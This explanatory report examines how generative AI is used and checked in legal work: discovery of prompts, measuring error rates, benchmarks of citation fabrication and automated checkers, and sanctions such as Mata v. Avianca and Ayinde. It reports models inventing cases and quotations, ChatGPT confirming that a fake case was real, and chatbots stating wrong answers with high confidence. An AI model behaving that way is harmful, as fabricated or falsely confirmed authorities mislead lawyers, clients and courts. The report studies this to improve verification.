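A firm could study its own use by logging every error its lawyers find. But a client who later sued for negligence might use the log to show that the firm knew how often the tool failed and kept using it. There is little direct evidence that this worry stops firms from keeping records, but opponents do seek records of AI use. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* reports that in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the defendants demanded all documents and information about a self-represented plaintiff's use of AI tools. The court refused, treating her ChatGPT conversations as protected work product.

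Expert witnesses have had less protection. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party to produce the prompts its expert had used to narrow down the documents behind her report, according to Spencer Fane. In what appears to be the same case, a district judge has held that such prompts are part of the basis for an expert's opinions, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). No complete record of the prompts existed, so not keeping a log can also cause problems.

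In ordinary legal work, firms have reason to record their checks of AI output, because the record protects a lawyer who checked carefully. They also have reason to avoid keeping a running count of the tool's mistakes, which researchers need but which would mostly help an opponent. Public bodies may be more open. Williams notes that New York's court system keeps the prompts of its judges and staff as official records, subject to audit and disclosure. These records could one day give researchers a source that no private firm offers.

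### Disputed answers, late discoveries and changing products

Even with complete access, researchers would still have to decide which outputs were wrong. Williams points out that the correct answer in legal work depends on the jurisdiction, the state of the case law and what the client is trying to achieve. Even simple judgments vary. An independent annotator with law school experience judged whether 100 passages were relevant to defenders' queries, and agreed with Stammbach and colleagues at a kappa of only 0.36, compared with 0.644 for the attorneys who graded Legal Research Bench. Two-thirds of the disagreements arose because the annotator accepted slightly relevant passages that the researchers had rejected. A lenient grader may still rank tools correctly, since every tool benefits, but will underestimate their error rates.

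The client's outcome would be a more objective measure, but it can take years to learn. Suppose a model misreads a renewal clause in 2026 and nobody notices until the contract renews in 2031. The firm may have changed products twice by then. Under its agreement, Harvey deletes a departing customer's prompts, outputs and documents within 30 days unless the customer instructs otherwise. Unless the firm kept its own copy, nobody could tell whether the model or the lawyer made the mistake.

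Researchers can use earlier signals, such as how much a lawyer changes a draft before sending it out. Williams warns that a high acceptance rate may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient. Hiding a few known errors in the drafts would help researchers tell which explanation is right, provided someone removed the errors before the work left the office.

Products also change faster than researchers can publish. A product's performance can change under the same name, and even an unchanged tool can become wrong when a court overrules a case. Researchers who test the tool alone can address this by keeping their questions private and running them again, and Williams cites a proposal to do so every quarter. Trials with people are much harder to repeat. Their findings about accuracy may be out of date within a year, but findings about behaviour, such as how often readers open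 the cited source, could stay useful for longer.

### Document review, where measurement works

Lawyers have solved most of these problems for one task, finding relevant documents during discovery. This is the stage of a US civil case when each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search a million emails. In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label some of the documents, and software uses those labels to predict which others are relevant. Two measures of its performance are recall, the share of all relevant documents that the software found, and precision, the share of the documents it flagged that are relevant.

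Lawyers can estimate either number without reading all one million emails. If the software flags 120,000 and sets aside the other 880,000, for example, they can read a random sample from each group.

| Pile | Documents | Lawyers read | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 (80%) | 96,000 |
| Set aside | 880,000 | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 17,600 |

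Precision is about 80%, and recall is

96,000 / (96,000 + 17,600) ≈ 84.5%

The main uncertainty comes from the second sample. It contained 40 relevant documents out of 2,000, so the true share in the pile it was drawn from is probably between 1.4% and 2.6%, which puts recall between about 81% and 89%. At a minute per document, the lawyers would spend 58 hours reading the samples, compared with nearly 17,000 hours reading everything.

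A federal court in New York accepted this kind of review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. Williams reports that courts have accepted it for over a decade because its reliability can be measured, and attributes that measurability to three features of the task. The software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate, so courts can compare the measured rate with it directly. However, recall counts a trivial email the same as one that decides the case, and measuring it accurately depends on lawyers labeling the documents correctly.

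The dispute over the expert's prompts was about a similar kind of sorting. If the rejected documents still exist and the expert can say what she was looking for, the other side could sample them to estimate how much the prompts missed, even without a complete record. The sample would not show why the prompts missed it.

A brief written by a language model lacks all three features. There is no fixed set of authorities that it should have cited, so checking a sample can't reveal a missing case. Judging the argument properly may take as long as writing it. Courts also don't accept a small percentage of invented cases the way they accept a small percentage of missed emails. If 1% of a tool's citations were fabricated and the errors were spread at random, about 26% of briefs with 30 citations would contain at least one fabricated citation (1 − 0.99³⁰).

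Williams goes too far in concluding that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document because it is unique. Researchers can collect a thousand briefs from the same tool and count the invented cases, and a lawyer could use the result to judge the risk in the next brief. The count could not show that the next brief is clean, but the lawyer can check that directly, since 30 citations are few enough to look up without sampling. TAR's methods offer no good way to estimate which authorities and arguments the brief left out.

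### Ways round the obstacles

Public filings are the easiest source to study. Researchers can check every citation in a thousand briefs without anyone's permission, and repeat the check each year. But filings contain only the errors that survived checking, so researchers can't tell how many the lawyer caught, and they can rarely tell whether AI wrote the text. Filings also exclude advice and contracts that never reach a court.

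Courts and public defenders make good partners because they have large caseloads, a public purpose and no product to sell. They can supply real questions and people who know what a useful answer looks like. They also decide which uses are safe enough to try, so the New Jersey project's findings on search may have little relevance to a commercial firm where associates draft whole memos with AI. A partner office can also keep the most sensitive data, as the defenders did.

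Chat logs cover far more people, but the logs that companies keep longest come mostly from consumers. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) compared the privacy terms of the main AI companies. From September 2025, Anthropic kept consumer conversations for up to five years unless the user opted out of training, while business customers still had separate protections and could arrange for no retention. Law firms with careful contracts are therefore likely to leave the fewest records.

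Test software that runs inside the firm comes closest to real practice. Williams proposes a portable version that an office could run on its own files, so that the documents stay on its computers and only the scores leave. Williams also cites a 2026 Axiom survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working. But existing test software needs technical staff, and Harvey's ban on automated scraping might rule out a program that collects answers from its product unless the company agreed. Someone would also have to write the correct answers for each firm's files, and two firms might write them differently.

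Firms would learn much more by pooling their results. If a tool invents a case in one memo in a hundred, a firm that checks 50 memos has about a 60% chance of finding none and may conclude that the tool is safe. Twenty such firms, using the same checks on a total of 1,000 memos, should find about ten. Publishing only the combined figure would make it harder for an opponent to use the result against any one firm, although the opponent could still demand that firm's own scores in a lawsuit. The firms that volunteered would probably be the ones with the most careful lawyers, so the pooled error rate would likely be lower than the rate across the profession.

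## Checking AI output: methods, error rates and cost

A firm that can't measure how often its AI tool makes mistakes can still check each document before sending it out. In a court filing, most of that work concerns the citations, each of which needs several different checks. Software does some of these checks very well, but others still require a lawyer to read the case.

### Checking one citation

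*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives a typical example of a sentence that needs checking: "Due process requires notice reasonably calculated to apprise interested parties," with a citation to *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.*, 339 U.S. 306, 314 (1950). Suppose the sentence appears in a brief for a homeowner whose house was sold by the state for unpaid tax after the state's warning letter came back unclaimed.

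A database search for "339 U.S. 306" shows in seconds whether the case exists and whether the name matches the number.

A search result on Westlaw or Lexis doesn't quite prove that a case is real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both services loaded the text of a fake case in 2023, after the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached it to the sanctions opinion. They removed it within days, but both have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same number, so the lawyer has to open the link and check the case name.

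A case that a search fails to find may still be real. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written text against two versions of one country's court records, built ten weeks apart. Between 15% and 21% of the citations looked fabricated when checked against one version, compared with between 0.1% and 1.1% against the other.

The lawyer next checks the quotation by searching the opinion for its exact words. If the brief quotes "notice reasonably calculated to apprise interested parties", the search will fail because the Court wrote "under all the circumstances" in the middle of that phrase. The lawyer can fix the quotation with an ellipsis. Checking that the words are on page 314 requires a copy with the official page numbers, which many free copies lack.

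Someone then has to read enough of the opinion to confirm that it supports the sentence citing it, as *Mullane* does. To check whether the opinion is still good law, lawyers use a citator, such as the service behind Westlaw's red flags. CourtListener, a free archive, has no citator.

The brief would pass all these checks and still omit the homeowner's best case, *Jones v. Flowers* (2006). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a state whose notice of a tax sale comes back unclaimed must take further reasonable steps, if practicable, to notify the owner before selling the house. Checking the citation to *Mullane* would not reveal the omission.

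### How often models cite false cases

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, on 92 drafting prompts. They based the prompts on real filings that had contained false citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases.

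About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to be explained by chance. These are low estimates of the total error rate because a real case cited for the wrong point counted as correct. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so lawyers have more to check.

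OpenAI has since replaced all eight models, so 6.57% is not a current figure. The closest recent evidence is from *NitiBench+*, which covers Thai statutes. The proprietary models it tested invented almost no sections, whether they had a search tool or answered from memory. Some other models still invented many sections when they had the tool, up to 23.8% of their citations, but those models rarely or never used it.

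Searching does much less to ensure that a source supports the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, taking most of its legal questions from the Stanford test of research products. Even the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, made false or unsupported claims about 30% of the time. Usually the source was real but did not contain the stated detail. The questions were deliberately difficult, and the model is a year old.

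### How well software finds the errors

To test automatic checking, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers were using language models, and put errors into half. The other 300 are older models' statements of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand. They tested the checkers on 390 of the excerpts.

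GPT-5, working as an agent that could search CourtListener and the web, found 84.4% of the errors (its recall). Without those tools it found 58.2%. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision and is low if either is low, was 55.0%:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Solving for precision gives

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 40.8%

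About three in five of its warnings were false alarms. The researchers also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citations found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint pages found | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed holdings found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
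| All errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Warnings that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

Claude Code has the better F1 score, but a lawyer might still prefer GPT-5, because a missed error can reach the court while a false alarm only takes time to dismiss. However, based on the percentages, GPT-5 raised roughly 385 false alarms over about 1,000 correct citations. At the reported rates, a brief with 30 citations would produce about 11 false alarms with GPT-5 and about two with Claude Code. After dismissing many false alarms, a lawyer may check later warnings less carefully.

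Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% of them as false, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. A few apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659".

The non-existent cases were easier to detect than those a model usually invents, which makes the perfect score on them less impressive. Liu and colleagues created them by inventing series of law reports, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", and a good checker can reject such a citation without looking anything up. A model's own inventions normally name a real series. The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000. Even on these short excerpts, GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps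 each. It missed 49 errors, 18 of them because it reached the limit of 30 steps.

### Whether software can tell what a case supports

Checking is easier if the software already has the right opinion. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. The models had to say whether the decision supported each claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, while GPT-5 caught 83.2% of misdescribed holdings in the other benchmark. The two figures measure different things, but much of the gap probably comes from GPT-5 having to find and search the opinion itself.

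Across the seven models, 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted passed as supported, as did 15.4% of the claims it did not address. The second kind of mistake is more worrying, because a model writing a brief often adds a plausible detail that the court never mentioned.

Some of these mistakes are debatable. One claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The opinion identified the offence only by section number, so the benchmark counted "supported" as wrong, although most lawyers would accept the description. A language model wrote most of the claims, basing them on real examples that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted, which may have helped Gemini 3 Flash's score.

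Page numbers are harder to check. In the blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute poor results on wrong pinpoints to a lack of access to official page numbers. Verma's test suggests that access is only part of the problem. He gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the sentence that cited it. They caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept any page on the same topic. Some of the pages labeled wrong may have supported the sentence, since three legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with only 84% to 88% of the labels.

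A second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes. In Demir and Canbaz's test, there were only eight claims that all seven models got wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* tested a low-cost version of this approach on passages from court opinions. Models had to pick the holding that a citation stood for or answer that none of the options fitted. When none fitted, general-purpose models still picked one in 38% to 86% of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash on its own chose a wrong holding for 18.4% of all the passages. Accepting its answer only when a small second model agreed cut that to 9.4% and added about 1% to the cost, but it also raised unnecessary referrals to a person from 3.0% to 12.7%.

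### What a check leaves behind

Suppose a model drafts a brief with 30 citations, each with a 6.57% chance of being false. The chance of at least one false citation is

1 − (1 − 0.0657)³⁰ ≈ 87%

If a check catches 84.4% of the false citations and the lawyer fixes all of those, each citation has a remaining risk of 0.0657 × 0.156, or about 1.0%. The chance that the brief still contains a false citation is then

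1 − (1 − 0.0102)³⁰ ≈ 27%

Even a check that seems good would leave a false citation in more than one brief in four. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, but they probably cluster, because a model that invents one case on an obscure point is likely to invent another. If so, fewer briefs would contain errors, but those that did would contain more of them.

The estimate also assumes that the 84.4% applies to these particular errors, which is doubtful. The 6.57% covers only non-existent cases and mismatched names, and GPT-5 caught all 88 of those in the benchmark. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, which would leave a false citation in around 6% of briefs. Realistic fabrications might be harder to catch, so even these figures could be too low.

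But the 6.57% also leaves out misdescribed holdings, of which the checker missed about one in six. If 5% of citations misdescribed a holding (a figure chosen only for illustration), about 22% of briefs would still contain such an error after the check. The 27% is therefore best taken as an example of how small risks add up over 30 citations. Most of the bad citations left after a software check are likely to be to real cases that don't say what the brief claims, and a lawyer can find those only by reading the cases.

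### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that checking AI output may cancel the benefit of using it. Models have no way to determine whether their output is true and don't show how they reached it, while lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court. Any time AI saves therefore creates a matching need for manual checking, and the net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). The paper's conclusion is bolder, calling the net value of AI to legal practice "grossly overestimated", according to the legal news site Above the Law.

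Checking a model's citations could plausibly take longer than the drafting time the model saves. When Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check about 120 claims against academic papers, the work took around ten hours, or five minutes per claim. At that speed, checking 30 citations would take roughly two and a half hours, which is more than a model would save by cutting two hours of drafting. Long court opinions could take longer to check.

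However, a lawyer who writes a brief without AI also has to read the cases, so a fair comparison counts only the extra checking that AI makes necessary. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, similarly argues that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers take. The critique's own evidence is little better, since it appears to come from the RSGI study of Harvey's customers, in which the savings were mostly the customers' own estimates.

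In a reply below the critique, a reader identifies one way that checking AI output does add work. A lawyer can spend a long time looking for an invented case before concluding that it does not exist, a problem that rarely arises in conventional research. The search may take a minute with Westlaw, but someone relying on free databases may never get a clear answer.

The paradox is most convincing for legal research, where checking an answer can take nearly as long as finding it. It is weaker where the output points to a short passage in a document the lawyer already has. In the Los Angeles trial on default judgments, students with the AI assistant were faster and more accurate than those without it, even counting the time they spent checking. A lawyer who was present when a client agreed to something the day before can also quickly check a letter confirming it.

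Software can make more tasks cheaper to check. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for checking summaries of depositions, the transcripts of witnesses' sworn testimony before trial. The nine transcripts in the paper's collection average about 3,760 lines. A model extracts a list of facts from the transcript, each linked to a page and line, and compares the list with the summary. In one example, the summary gave the value of a "life insurance policy" as $10 million, and the prototype reported that the cited testimony supported the amount but not the words "life insurance".

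The prototype also lists facts that the summary leaves out, which ordinary citation checking can't do. The list would still omit any fact that the model failed to extract. Farzi and colleagues report no trial with users, so it isn't known how much time the prototype saves.

### Why people skip the check

Better models may make checking feel less worthwhile. At five minutes per citation and an error rate of 6.57%, a lawyer finds one false citation for every 76 minutes of checking. At 1.23%, it takes nearly seven hours. A lawyer using the more accurate model will usually check a whole brief and find nothing, and may stop checking as a result. Liu and colleagues note that lawyers caught with false citations have already told courts that they lacked the time to check.

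*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had met several fabricated citations rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had met none. This suggests that people learn to check from bad experiences, though the cause could run the other way, because students who check more will find more fabrications. Most of the students knew that filing an invented case could put them in contempt of court, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

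A model's confidence is a poor guide to what needs checking. John and colleagues also asked three chatbots to decide 60 contract problems and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI was wrong on 31.7% of the problems while rating its confidence at least 9, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2. The researchers had told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have made them sound surer than usual.

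There is less direct evidence that fluent writing itself causes the trust. The Reddit posts that Owens and colleagues studied suggest that it does but can't prove it. A better test would give readers the same legal error in polished and clumsy prose and count how many caught it in each. Many lawyers are already wary. Stammbach and colleagues cite interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

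That wariness may not extend to a familiar legal database. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

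## How an unchecked citation leads to a court sanction

A lawyer who files AI output without checking it usually breaks rules that long predate language models. Those rules make whoever signs a filing responsible for its contents, so US courts rarely need a special rule on AI to impose a sanction (a penalty for misconduct in a case). The severity of the sanction depends a good deal on what the lawyer does after someone notices the error.

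### What a signature certifies

The main rule in federal trial courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, requires a signature on every written motion or similar paper. The signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A lawyer can meet this standard and still lose the argument, but Judge Castel held in *Mata v. Avianca* that a fake opinion is not existing law and is no ground for changing it.

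The certificate also covers "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a case after learning that it is invented breaks the rule again.

An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first send the lawyer the motion and wait 21 days. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent can't file the motion. A judge can also act without a motion by ordering the lawyer to "show cause", or explain why the court should not impose a sanction, and the 21-day grace period doesn't apply to that order. In either case, the law firm shares responsibility unless the circumstances are exceptional, and the penalty can be no heavier than needed to deter the lawyer and others like them.

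Judges have other powers to sanction lawyers, and each requires a different state of mind on the lawyer's part. The table follows the law of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New York, except where noted.

| Power | When a court can use it | State of mind | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | The lawyer did not fix the paper within 21 days | Unreasonable conduct is enough | Fine, opponent's fees, non-monetary orders |
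| Rule 11, on the judge's initiative | After an order to show cause | Bad faith | Fine paid to the court, non-monetary orders |
| Inherent power | Any abuse of the court's process | Bad faith | Almost any suitable sanction, including fees |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | A lawyer drags out a case "unreasonably and vexatiously" | Bad faith or recklessness, depending on the region | The extra costs and fees that resulted |

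Bad faith is easier to prove than the term suggests because it includes "conscious avoidance", in which a person strongly suspects that something is false and deliberately avoids finding out. Carelessness alone does not amount to bad faith.

### Professional duties and newer court rules

State rules of professional conduct add duties that apply whether or not a lawyer goes to court. The American Bar Association's Model Rules require lawyers to be competent, which includes keeping up with the risks of the technology they use. They forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court or leaving one uncorrected. Partners and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that colleagues and staff comply.

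The association applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). As Williams explains, under the opinion lawyers should understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and how much they should check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". For example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of 50 leases against the originals and found them accurate might reasonably read fewer of the next 500 leases.

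This allowance is of little use for citations in a court filing, because Rule 11 concerns the inquiry a lawyer made before submitting that particular filing. A tool with an excellent record can still fabricate the next case it cites.

Some courts have added rules that mention AI by name. New York's state courts adopted one, Part 161, in March 2026, and it took effect on June 1. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) states that lawyers and parties should not have to disclose their use of AI, because their duties are the same whether or not they used it. The order also contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt, under which a signature certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed the paper and that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. In a notice to lawyers, the New York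 State Unified Court System (2026) presents this review as a requirement of Part 161 itself, but strictly it applies only where a judge has adopted the model rule.

As worded, the model rule is stricter than Rule 11 because the signer vouches for the result, not only for a reasonable inquiry. But it mentions only fabricated or fictitious material, so a brief that misdescribes a real case may be covered only by the older duties. Florida's wording is better on this point. In late May 2026, the state's Supreme Court amended its rules to make filers verify that their authorities exist and "are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports.

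Others want lawyers to disclose AI use. A bill in New York's legislature would require a separate affidavit disclosing the use of generative AI and certifying that a person had checked the content, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a standing order by Broderick, a federal judge in New York, that includes a sample certificate. Lawyers who omit the certificate could face sanctions.

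The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate but decided against it. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, recounts that the court published a draft rule and received 13 comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court agreed. A certificate might still remind a hurried lawyer to check, and would make it harder to plead ignorance afterwards, but a lawyer who signs filings without reading them could sign the certificate without reading it too.

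### From filing to fine in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts, had to write the reply.

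Schwartz's firm had a research service with limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine". He first told it to "argue" that an airline's bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and later to "show me more cases". Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had checked the style and grammar but had read none of the cases.

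On March 15, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. Judge Kevin Castel also searched and could not find several. LoDuca forwarded Avianca's reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but testified that he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. Neither withdrew the filing.

In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of the cases. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25, LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with ChatGPT's excerpts attached. One of the supposed opinions, *Varghese*, began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a claim by a man who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight.

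*Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023) gave LoDuca until May 26 to respond in writing and set a hearing for June 8, where he could call witnesses. A second order added Schwartz and the firm to the proceeding.

Schwartz admitted on May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's warning, that ChatGPT had produced the cases. He called it a "supplement" to his research, but conceded at the hearing that it had been his research. He had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and the reply was yes. He cited this reply in one statement as proof that ChatGPT had misled him, but said in a later one that it had confirmed his suspicions.

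Avianca had not asked for sanctions, so Castel was acting on his own initiative and had to find bad faith. In Schwartz's case he found it mainly in the April affidavit, because by then Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and not told the court. Sloppy research alone would have been unreasonable but not bad faith, so if Schwartz had admitted the problem in March, Castel might have had no basis for sanctioning him under this standard. LoDuca was in a weaker position from the start, because signing without any inquiry was itself bad faith, and his false story about the vacation added to it. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had come clean in March or April.

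The two lawyers and their firm were jointly fined $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel took account of their remorse, their clean records and the heavy publicity. He didn't order training, because the firm had already arranged some. Nor did he order them to pay Avianca's fees, because Avianca hadn't asked for them. He also declined to sanction them under section 1927, because the fake cases had done several kinds of harm but had not been a delaying tactic.

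Judges in several later cases have referred lawyers to the bar authorities, who can suspend or remove a lawyer's licence, though Castel did not do so in his order.

### What judges weigh

More false citations don't always bring a larger fine. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief and fined the lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500. The *Mata* fine was $5,000 for six invented opinions. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the *Fletcher* fine had more to do with Hersh's answers than with the number of errors. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges checked the summaries on the websites she named and found none of the false quotations. According to Legal Newsline, she might have avoided the sanction by being frank.

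Refusing to answer a court's questions about citations makes matters worse. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers to say who had written their briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations, and the lawyers defied the order. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports that the court found these questions did not breach attorney-client privilege or work product protection. The court fined each lawyer $15,000, citing the defiance, further misconduct and earlier discipline for lack of candour. Courts may protect a lawyer's prompts from an opponent, but that protection evidently doesn't let the lawyer refuse to tell a judge how a false citation got into a brief.

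Compensating the opponent often costs the lawyer more than the fine. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case, *Heimkes*, in which a lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 for the time the other side spent on his fabrications. The amount depends on how long the opponent's lawyers worked and what they charge, so two equally careless lawyers can pay very different sums.

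Judges also divide responsibility among the people involved. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an out-of-state lawyer had to pay more than $80,000 of the defendants' fees, and the local lawyer who was supposed to participate meaningfully in the case had to pay about $14,000 more. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, the firm had to pay $49,500 and the individual lawyer $10,000. The client can suffer too. Rule 11 doesn't allow a court to fine a represented client for the lawyer's unfounded legal arguments, but the *Couvrette* court permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

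A court may reduce the sanction if the lawyer has already faced consequences outside the courtroom. *Mata* was an early example. A clearer one is *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in which a federal prosecutor filed an AI-drafted brief with invented quotations and was not candid about it. The court thought serious sanctions would ordinarily be justified, but it only reprimanded him publicly because of what had already happened to his career.

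### England's *Ayinde* judgment

English judges reached similar conclusions in June 2025 using different powers. The leading judgment, *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), deals with two unrelated cases.

In the first case, a homeless man challenged Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed its decision on his case. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted grounds that cited five non-existent cases. She also wrote that the council had to provide housing, although the statute provides only that it "may". When the council's solicitor asked about the cases, Forey drafted a reply that called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them, and the law centre that had hired her sent it. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre each to pay the council £2,000 under a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay costs caused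 by their own misconduct.

In the second case, a businessman sued a Qatari bank for £89.4 million. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the rest did not support the argument. The businessman had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

An English court can publicly criticise a lawyer, order costs, throw out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator or begin proceedings for contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. It can also ask the police to investigate the worst cases. A lawyer is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Negligence is not enough, just as it is not enough for a finding of bad faith in New York.

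Sharp thought that Forey had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt. Forey had suggested that she might instead have picked up AI summaries from an internet search without realising what they were, but she gave the court no evidence that the fake cases came from such a search. The court still decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because such proceedings could not examine how others had trained and supervised her. The solicitor in the second case had put far more false citations before the court, but Sharp accepted that he had not known they were false. One of the invented decisions bore the name of the judge hearing the application, so a deliberate deception could hardly have worked. The court referred Forey, this solicitor and the solicitor who ran the law centre to their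 regulators.

Sharp's list of relevant factors includes how the false material reached the court, whether the lawyer gave an immediate and truthful explanation, and the burden on everyone else, but not the number of citations. England is stricter than the US on the minimum response. Sharp held that public criticism alone will rarely be enough and that referral to a regulator will usually be appropriate, whereas the prosecutor in *Fivehouse* received only a reprimand. Sharp also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that courts may in future ask what they had done to prevent such errors.

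### The usual excuses

Saying that a colleague drafted the filing rarely helps the lawyer who signed it. LoDuca had trusted a colleague of more than 25 years and asked him no questions. Castel distinguished an earlier case in which a junior lawyer escaped sanctions after relying on a client's signed statement and the firm's files, with no reason to suspect that they were false. That case concerned a fact about the client, which a lawyer often has to take from someone else, whereas anyone can look up a published opinion. The excuse works better for people who did not sign and had no authority. Sharp cleared the law centre's paralegal completely because the paralegal had asked for the missing cases several times and followed her supervisor's instructions.

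A lawyer who signs a filing still has to make an inquiry when using a specialist legal tool. Paying for such a tool may make some reliance on it more reasonable, but the Stanford-led researchers had shown by 2024 that these tools make errors. Hersh's list of sources included two products with generative AI. Elrod replied that calling those products free case repositories was misleading if the quotations came from them.

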